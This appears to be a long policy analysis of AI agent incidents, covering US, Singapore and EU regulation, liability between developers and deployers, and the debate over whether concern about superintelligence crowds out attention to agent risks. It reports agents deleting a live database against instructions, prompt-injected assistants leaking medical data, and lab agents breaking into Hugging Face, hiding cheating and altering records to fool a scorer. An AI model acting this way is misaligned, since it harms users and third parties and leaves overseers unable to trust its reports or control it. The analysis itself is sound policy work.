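The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. Through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, NIST encourages industry to agree on standards and open protocols so that agents can act securely for their users and work with one another. It has also collected public comments on agent security, including Mallah's proposal for narrow permissions that expire by default.

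NIST began its work on AI incidents by considering what counts as one. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories. In the first, someone attacks an AI system, for instance by prompt injection. In the second, the system causes harm through misuse or malfunction, including reward hacking. NIST planned to update its existing cybersecurity guidance for the first category and write new recommendations for the second.

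The attacks on outside companies that summer made the second category urgent. In October, NIST, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices for agents that companies are already training and testing. The title, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), is misleading because "super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI in general.

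The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their set-up. They also recommend that companies state the limits of each task, keep agents from communicating through unintended channels, and route any network access through a monitored gateway. These recommendations closely match the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

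The agencies caution against relying only on AI to monitor AI, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that month that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because people cannot read so much data. Human reviewers could still check samples and the most serious alarms.

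NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. The deletion of Lemkin's database fits this definition, as does the attack on Hugging Face. A hijacking does not, because the agencies treat an attacker's planted text as an instruction. The distinction helps a company find the cause, since an agent that obeys planted text needs a different repair from one that exceeds its limits without instruction. But a person whose diagnosis leaks suffers the same harm either way, so a company that used only this definition for its incident reports would leave out hijackings that do as much damage.

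In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The October practices do advise companies to set up a channel for reports from outsiders and to coordinate with the people affected. But this advice is voluntary, so victims cannot enforce it, and it is addressed mainly to the companies whose agents cause the harm.

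### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Under this voluntary framework, organizations should assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make specific people accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users enough information and training to use it responsibly. The users' role in safety is the most distinctive element, since the October practices in the United States are mainly for developers and testers. Giving users this role is reasonable when they decide which accounts to connect, but less so when an employer has chosen the agent for them.

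Singapore also hosts the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, which does not bind companies either. A report on the risks of agents accompanied its 2026 edition.

### How advice can become a duty

Voluntary guidance can have legal effects. If a customer writes it into a contract, the supplier has to follow it. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and published guidance is evidence of what careful organizations do. A company that gave an agent unrestricted access to its only copy of a database would have trouble arguing that no one could have known this was unsafe.

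A statute can also bind companies to their own commitments. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain in it how they approach national standards, and comply with it. If a developer's framework adopts a NIST practice, the developer is legally required to follow it. However, a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

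### What the main laws require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. California passed the first, SB 53, in 2025. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law use largely the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | Start and maximum penalty |
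|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026; $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027; $1 million for a first violation |
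| Illinois SB 315 | The same groups as in California | Similar duties, a 72-hour deadline and an annual independent audit | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028; $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations, and companies that supply or use high-risk AI | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and for high-risk AI, keep logs and provide human oversight | In stages from 2025; for model developers, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

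The New York figures come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek those penalties. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European maximum is far higher for a large company. A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined €600 million.

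The definition of harm does most to limit the state laws. The Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A "critical safety incident", which the developer must report, is one of four things:

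1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

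The laws also differ in how anyone would discover a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes California for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois addresses this problem with audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a redacted report. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a weak framework could pass.

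The EU regulates both models and their uses. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control and help with cyberattacks. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that this code and the American state laws rely on the same method, in which developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability.

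The EU's separate rules on high-risk AI apply to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Most of them were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. For now, a company that makes an agent for sorting job applications has more time to comply than the company that makes the underlying model.

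### A business agent that deletes records

The frontier laws would almost certainly not apply if an agent deleted a customer's live database, as one did to Lemkin, even if the data, unlike his, could not be recovered. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model is usually not a frontier developer. Even a frontier developer would have nothing to report, because nobody would have been injured and the loss would be far below the $1 billion threshold for a single incident.

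The EU's high-risk rules would not cover a general programming agent either. EU data protection law might, since the accidental destruction of personal data is a breach under that law. The organization responsible for the data would have to notify a regulator within 72 hours, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Lemkin's database held records on executives, so a European company that lost the same data would at least have to consider whether it must notify the regulator.

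The customer would otherwise depend on ordinary liability. The contract would apply first, and software suppliers commonly cap what they will pay. In a negligence claim, the customer could point to an explicit instruction to change nothing, while the supplier could reply that the customer should have kept a backup. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the loss and whether they could have foreseen it.

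An EU directive makes it easier for individuals to claim compensation for defective products, including software, without proving negligence. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It covers destroyed data, such as family photos that a faulty agent deleted, but not data used for professional purposes, such as a business's customer records.

### A hijacked assistant that leaks data

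In the second case, an outsider plants text in a calendar invitation, and an employee's assistant sends the employee's medical appointments to the outsider. The attacker has probably committed a crime, but the victim may never find out who did it. The state frontier laws again don't apply, because the leak is not a catastrophe and the model did not deceive anyone to escape its developer's control.

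The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as an assistant that screens job applicants, to resist attempts to manipulate them through their inputs. This requirement does not apply to an ordinary office assistant. Data protection law covers such an assistant much better, because the employer must secure personal data, report many breaches within 72 hours, and tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In the United States, each state has its own law on notifying people of data breaches, and whether that law covers a calendar entry about a medical appointment depends on the state.

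If the employer ran critical infrastructure, a federal rule might eventually apply as well. The rule would require such organizations to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, but the rule was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). A hijacked agent that shut down a power company's systems would count as a substantial incident, but one leaked appointment would be too small.

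Liability for negligence would depend on what the employer and the supplier could reasonably have done. Each could have limited what the assistant could read or where it could send data. Companies and researchers have described these attacks publicly for years, so a supplier would have difficulty arguing that one was unforeseeable.

### A laboratory agent that attacks another company

The frontier laws come closest to covering the third case, in which a developer's own agent breaks into another company during training or testing. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face in July 2026, when only California's law was in force. The break-in would not fit three of that law's four categories of critical incident, since nobody was hurt and the losses were apparently far below $1 billion.

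The fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, might fit. Agents hid their cheating, and some altered records of what they had done. The test they were taking measured hacking and was not designed to provoke deception. But Wijk and colleagues found that in the cases they saw, the agents meant to fool an automated scorer, not people. The developer could argue that the scorer was not one of its "controls or monitoring", or that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The definition's ambiguity is a serious weakness in a law meant to inform governments about events like this one.

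In Illinois, the 72-hour deadline will start only when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that a critical incident has occurred. OpenAI detected the attack late, but its responders had found the agents' message board in June. Under the Illinois wording, one could argue that an organization has learned whatever its investigators have learned, even if its leaders didn't recognize its importance.

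The public might not hear about incident reports, because California's law exempts them from public records requests, according to a copy hosted by the law firm Sidley. Illinois also exempts them. Confidentiality encourages candour and protects security details, but neither state's requirement to inform the government extends to informing the company that was attacked.

Large developers must also send both states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. For laboratory agents, these summaries could matter more than incident reports because they cover unreleased models. The EU Act is weaker here because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, and OpenAI did not plan to release the model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. A developer might have to report an attack by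 a released model. The code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

Compensation would again depend on ordinary liability. The main US federal hacking law lets some victims sue, but it concerns intentional access, and OpenAI's staff did not intend their agents to enter Hugging Face. A negligence claim fits the facts better, and the warnings in May and June would help show that the company could have foreseen an escape. But US courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in, when the parties have no contract.

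| Case | State frontier laws | EU AI Act | Main remaining law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes records | Almost certainly not | Only if the use is high-risk | Contract, negligence, data protection |
| Hijacked assistant leaks data | No | Only if the use is high-risk | Data protection, breach notification, negligence |
| Laboratory agent attacks a company | Possibly, if it deceived its developer | Possibly, if the model is on the market | Negligence |

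### Developers, deployers or both

The state laws place duties on the companies that train frontier models, but not on deployers, the organizations that put agents to use. In the EU, by contrast, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign competent people to do so, keep the logs and watch for problems. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies similarly direct different parts of their advice to developers, vendors and operators.

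The best argument for putting duties on developers is that only they can fix the model. Some models are much easier to hijack than others, and a customer can't retrain a weak one. A developer can also spread the cost of a repair across its customers. A $1 million repair to a model used by 10,000 companies comes to $100 per company.

Deployers decide what an agent can access. A developer cannot know that a folder holds a company's only copy of its accounts, or that a customer has switched off approval for payments. If the developer had to pay for every loss, deployers would have less reason to limit access or keep backups, and the developer would probably raise prices or restrict legitimate uses. Making deployers pay for everything, however, could leave a dentist's office owing damages for a flaw in a model it could not inspect.

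The developer and the deployer should therefore each answer for what they control. For the developer, that means how the model behaves and accurate information about its weaknesses. For the deployer, it means access, supervision and backups. Many agents also involve a third company that builds the harness on a model it did not train. That company chooses the default permissions and can separate test databases from live ones, as Replit did after Lemkin's loss. The state frontier laws generally don't cover it. They also don't cover a testing partner like the one whose faulty set-up gave Claude internet access, unless that partner trains frontier models itself.

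The usual objection to shared duties is that each party will blame the others. Assigning each duty clearly reduces this problem, because a court can ask whether the harness company provided a safe default without first settling who was most at fault. A large supplier can also use its contracts to shift the cost onto small customers. To limit this, a law can forbid suppliers to sign away certain duties, as consumer law often does.

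### Whether size and compute thresholds suit agents

A threshold based on training compute is practical because developers can estimate the figure before training begins. It also suits dangers that come from a model's own abilities, such as skill at hacking, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The revenue threshold spares small companies the expense of frameworks and audits.

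Neither figure measures an agent's access or autonomy. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens it trained on. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, or about 1/140 of the states' threshold and 1/14 of the EU's. Yet this model stopped refusing most harmful requests once it had tools. Llama 3.1 70B, which often broke the bank's transfer policy, is at about 1/16 of the states' threshold.

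The Illinois General Assembly anticipated part of this problem in a separate bill, which found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But small models can already cause ordinary harm. One with access to payroll, for example, can pay the wrong people. The requirement that the damage come from a single incident creates another gap, because a thousand separate failures that each cost $2 million would do $2 billion in damage without any of them counting as a catastrophe.

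It would make more sense to base some duties for agents on what the agents can do, such as delete other people's records, move large sums or change outsiders' systems. This would be harder to administer than a compute threshold because users keep connecting new tools, agents sometimes gain access that nobody gave them, and a regulator couldn't inspect every change. The EU's list of high-risk uses is a workable approximation, but it doesn't cover a general-purpose agent that causes serious damage while doing a task not on the list.

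Thresholds could also vary with the cost of each duty. An audit may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so there is a good case for requiring it only of large companies. Reporting a serious incident, such as an agent wiping out a customer's records, costs much less. A report that takes ten hours of work at $50 an hour would cost $500, which even a small company could afford.

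## Whether fear of superintelligence leads to neglect of agent risks

The American laws on frontier AI deal mainly with catastrophes, so an agent that wipes out a customer's records falls outside them. Some critics see a wider pattern in gaps like this one. They think that people who fear superintelligence neglect the systems already in use. Applied to agents, the neglect objection has four premises:

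1. Superintelligence is speculative.
2. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
3. Concern about superintelligence takes them away from the risks of agents in use now.
4. They should be moved back.

Whether superintelligence is close and whether concern about it displaces work on agent safety are separate questions that need separate evidence. Superintelligence could be close, and concern about it could still draw staff away from simple repairs to office agents. Or it could be a fantasy that takes no one away from agent safety, because the people who worry about it would otherwise have worked on something unrelated. Most of the dispute is about the second question, which is also the hardest part to test.

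### The older dispute over near-term and long-term risks

The complaint that fear of superintelligence leads people to neglect more immediate AI risks predates today's agents. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces it to a 2016 warning that misguided fears about AI could divert resources. Researchers studying problems such as biased algorithms and those studying how to control very advanced AI already formed largely separate communities. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) argued that dividing the debate into these two camps was a mistake because their problems are connected.

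Prunkl and Whittlestone's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) separated ability, timing and certainty, which the term "near-term" combines, and added a fourth factor, how extreme the effects are. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) then looked for ways existing systems could worsen threats to humanity's survival, and Kasirzadeh later did the same with the accumulative path.

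The dispute became public after the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on "giant AI experiments", and in May hundreds of prominent people signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In June, a *Nature* editorial responded by urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and how they connect. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also argues against a sharp boundary between the two, noting that people often define AI safety as mainly about catastrophes.

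### What the critics argue

The best-known alternative to the superintelligence view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually because people first had to turn inventions into products and then adopt them. They regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They worry mainly that fear of it will lead to bad policy, and less that it will draw attention away from other risks. They argue that drastic measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer to make society more resilient.

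O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, makes the neglect objection most directly in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence draws attention, resources and regulation away from people AI is already harming, and that it suits the companies that build AI because it makes them look like humanity's reluctant guardians, who need huge investments and little regulation. The main examples are warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance and Palestinians whose neighborhoods are targets of automated weapons, not users of office agents.

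In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) blames the pursuit of superintelligence rather than the fear of it. Newport argues that people care less about the damage they do along the way when they believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever. Newport compares the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one will last long enough to win a navigation contest.

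In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) say there is no basis for expecting companies to build AGI soon. They attribute the attack on Hugging Face to reward hacking and hold OpenAI fully responsible, because it trained its models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and supervised the models poorly. They object to saying that the agents "went rogue" because this implies that software can be to blame. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) also reject that description but accept that AI poses risks.

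These critics agree that superintelligence gets too much credence but disagree about what it distracts from. Hattiangadi and colleagues worry most about the climate, because they expect fossil fuels to supply most of AI's additional energy. Newport says that millions of programmers use agents every day "with minimal issues", which implies that the danger comes from reckless experiments rather than ordinary products. Someone could fully accept O'Sullivan's or Newport's argument and still see no reason to spend more on securing an AI office assistant.

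Narayanan and Kapoor have paid the most attention to agents. Narayanan leads a Princeton team that studies how to evaluate them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026) discusses the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in more than 13,000 words and offers a middle ground between the views of the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

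Debate about superintelligence has evidently drawn in two of the idea's leading skeptics, a small example of displacement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the success of their essay had persuaded them to write more about AI's medium-term future and less about its present effects.

### Whether superintelligence is speculative

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so any claim about one is a forecast. In November 2026, some prominent forecasters moved their dates much closer. All the contributors to the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, the earliest forecast among them was a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The contributors also give a 35–65% chance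 that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. If that estimate is wrong, or if the acceleration stops at a problem AI can't solve, the forecast could be far too early. Hattiangadi and colleagues point out that progress could stall because of hardware, data or some missing idea about how minds work. Newport thinks many key innovations are still missing, and that companies avoid explaining how they would build a superintelligence by saying their models will work it out.

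These are good reasons for doubt, but Hattiangadi and colleagues go further and conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of catastrophe should be minuscule. The lack of a detailed plan doesn't justify that conclusion, because developers have often trained models without knowing which abilities would result. Hattiangadi and colleagues also ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than people when people don't know how. But AI has already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, so the fact that its makers don't know a solution is weak evidence that it can't find one.

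Some earlier arguments are out of date. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, partly on the grounds that there was no evidence that agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. About 14 months later, OpenAI's agents were doing research tasks that would take people days. The advice might still be right, but it now needs a different justification.

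Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. Williams doubts that superintelligence will arrive as quickly, or transform the world as abruptly, as its most confident forecasters expect, but knows of no decisive argument against them and thinks they have a better record than many critics. In 2022, for example, a group of forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. This result doesn't validate forecasts of superintelligence, which is a far larger claim, but it is a reason not to dismiss the people who make them.

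In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the normal-technology view holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself, and said people should take this possibility seriously.

Superintelligence is therefore speculative in the sense of being uncertain, but not negligible. Even if the AI Futures Project's lower figure of 35% were ten times too high, AI would still have a 3.5% chance of surpassing top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That is not the chance of a catastrophe, but it is high enough to justify preparing. A short forecast would not refute the objection that fear of superintelligence leads to neglect of agent risks, because lawmakers who expect superintelligence in two years might see little point in spending a year on rules for office software.

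### What limited attention implies

Attention is limited, but concern about superintelligence reduces attention to agent risks only if it displaces that subject and not some other one. Suppose a legislative committee holds 20 hearings a year, six of them on AI, including two on agents. After an alarming warning, it decides to hold four on superintelligence.

| How the committee makes room | Hearings left for agents |
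|---|---|
| Cuts all its other subjects in proportion | 1.6 |
| Takes all four from the six on AI | 0.7 |
| Doubles its AI hearings to 12 and divides the other eight as before | 2.7 |

The same warning can therefore reduce or increase the attention that agents receive. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined how warnings might reduce it. Critics say that warnings about extinction attract investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion toward the future, and lead politicians to legislate for it. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

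They find most of the links unsupported. For example, investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings about extinction do. They also argue that warning people about AI would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, since it could lead to more. They concede some tradeoffs exist, such as that removing biased material from training data could reduce discrimination without reducing the risk of extinction.

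One of the paper's contributors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves. A more serious limitation is that the paper relies on a few examples to answer questions about how institutions spend their time. A lack of strong evidence that fear of superintelligence distracts institutions from agent risks is not good evidence that it doesn't.

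### Effects on public concern

The best experimental evidence is about the public. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news headlines and introductions about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much impact they would have. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, used all three measures to check the earlier results.

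| Effect of reading about existential risks | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

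Only the 0.42-point drop looks like evidence of distraction. It narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger experiment. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this result as settling the matter, stating that Hoes checked the claim of distraction and that it "simply is not true". The experiments support a narrower conclusion. They measured the effect of reading a few headlines once, not of hearing warnings for years. The immediate harms they covered were problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, not hijacked or overreaching agents. Participants could also give high ratings to both extinction and bias, so the ratings don't show how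 legislators would divide limited time between them.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the result more cautiously, as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but not as an answer to what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

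Warnings about extinction may also have had too little influence on the public to draw much attention away from other risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that public concern rises when the subject is closer to people's daily lives, such as jobs or mental health. It argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement.

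In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) complained that in September 2026 safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public discussion and policy debate about AI. Sinha named two triggers: the attack on Hugging Face, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But the attack involved existing agents, so it drew attention to their risks as well as to superintelligence.

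Some of that attention did go to practical security. In *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, Kahn (2026) told *Fortune* readers that all companies should rethink how they secure their agents. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations that pledged to share tools for protecting software and agents. The organizations were frustrated that Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because it couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A pledge is not a working safeguard, but these responses don't fit the idea that alarm about superintelligence simply leads people to neglect agent risks.

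### What safety researchers study

If concern about superintelligence dominated research, many published papers would address it. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, followed citations from influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers on AI safety. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system unreliable. Others studied attacks, monitoring and safe exploration by learning systems. Only a few discussed existential risk directly.

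Safety research as a whole had therefore not abandoned present problems. But the search included "robust", a common word in work on noisy data, which may have increased that group's share. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also note that they largely left out preprints, company research and online forums, where much of the discussion of superintelligence takes place.

The review offers little evidence about agents like today's because its search ended on November 1, 2023, only months after AutoGPT was released. Many of the papers study "agents", but these were mostly programs that learned by trial and error in simulations and had no access to people's email. A count of papers also can't show what researchers would have studied if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

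Some people in AI safety complain that the field studied the faults of chat models, such as bias and inaccuracy, and largely overlooked the greater dangers of agents built on them. The experiments comparing models' refusals in chat and with tools support part of this complaint, but some researchers did anticipate these dangers, including Chan and colleagues in 2023 and Toner and colleagues in 2024.

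This complaint also offers little support for the objection that fear of superintelligence leads to neglect of agent risks. The people who make the complaint want more work on superintelligence, because they expect the worst agents to be superintelligent. If researchers concentrated on chat models because those were the products people used, fear of superintelligence had little to do with their neglect of agents.

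Interest in agents has since grown quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found more than twice as many papers mentioning "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. Many of these papers are probably about making agents more useful, so the growth doesn't measure work on safety. But it shows that many researchers could turn to agents while the debate about superintelligence continued.

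### What developers disclose about their agents

The *AI Agent Index* is a better test of neglect by companies because it covers products in use. Staufer and colleagues examined public information on 30 leading agents as of the end of 2025 and asked the developers to correct any errors. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as internal test results, whether outsiders had tested it, and whether it ran in a sandbox. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56%. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than just the underlying model.

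| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow | 13 | 66% |
| Browser | 5 | 60% |
| Chat with tools | 12 | 44% |

The gaps are large, but fear of superintelligence doesn't seem to be the cause. Staufer and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which concentrate on existential risks and on whether models behave as intended, were among the companies that disclosed the most. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. Suppliers of business software, which define safety mainly as data security and compliance with standards, disclosed the least. If fear of superintelligence were the main reason for neglecting agent risks, the companies most concerned with it should have disclosed less.

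The pattern has other explanations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are large, wealthy and closely scrutinized, and might disclose more whatever they believed about the future. Disclosure also differs from practice, and Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves. A business supplier may test its agents carefully and publish nothing, and a long safety report may omit the most ordinary failures.

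### What happens to money and lawmakers' time

O'Sullivan argues that philanthropists connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, have influenced what researchers study and what governments worry about. But their grants for superintelligence research took money from agent security only if they would otherwise have funded it, and many of them might have chosen malaria nets instead. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that organizations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding after the warnings of 2023, and that public interest in their subjects held steady or grew. This evidence is about bias and similar harms, so it doesn't show whether agent security lost funding.

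Institutions that worry about extreme risks can also produce useful work on ordinary agents. Britain's AISI, which O'Sullivan criticizes for a mandate that centers on extreme, hypothetical risks, helped CAISI test hijacking. The outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face came from METR and Redwood Research, which are both concerned with catastrophic risk. Without this concern, people would probably know less about how existing agents fail.

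On legislation, both sides have cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. Swoboda and colleagues point out that it addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. O'Sullivan replies, in effect, that the order mentioned these subjects but placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. Both descriptions can be true, since the order looks balanced if one counts its topics but more concerned with powerful future systems if one compares its binding duties.

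Swoboda and colleagues also cite California, where the governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. That example is weaker now that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. But those laws aren't evidence that legislators would otherwise have written rules for ordinary agents, and California's legislature also passed its rule on liability when an AI acts autonomously.

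A proper test would compare the number of hearings and bills on agents, and of regulatory staff assigned to them, before and after warnings about superintelligence became prominent. It would also need a comparison case, such as a country where the warnings received little attention, to account for the rapid growth in the use of agents. Until someone does this, claims about how the warnings affect lawmakers' time rest mostly on examples.

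### Commercial pressure and the race to build AI

Companies have reasons to neglect agent safety that don't depend on any view of superintelligence. A new feature helps sell a product, while customers rarely notice an attack that a safeguard prevented. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents had published scores for ability, but that these nine often lacked published safety tests. They also found that suppliers of tools for building agents often leave protection to the customer, who can't inspect the underlying model.

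Anthropic talks about catastrophic risk more than most companies do, yet it reported that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. In April, it froze changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use, including tasks that were broken or that rewarded cheating. Its concern about catastrophic risk evidently had not prevented the backlog, but nothing in its account suggests that the concern caused it.

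In Newport's version of the objection, fear of superintelligence can make a company hurry because it believes a less careful rival will otherwise build it first, and hurried work can leave agents poorly contained. O'Sullivan describes the same logic, in which "speed becomes safety". This explanation is more plausible than the idea that engineers forget about agents because they are thinking about extinction. But the evidence about motives is thin. Newport relies on conversations with people connected to the companies, and acknowledges that OpenAI may also have wanted a good test result before selling shares to the public.

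Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, where some researchers joined them, and it paused most new product features at a commercial sacrifice. People sometimes cite this as a sign that companies do act on present risks. The effort began in early April, so it was not a response to the incidents the company discovered in July. Anthropic gave three reasons for it: its models had become attractive targets for well-resourced attackers, its own use of autonomous agents had outgrown its methods for monitoring them, and its infrastructure was expanding quickly.

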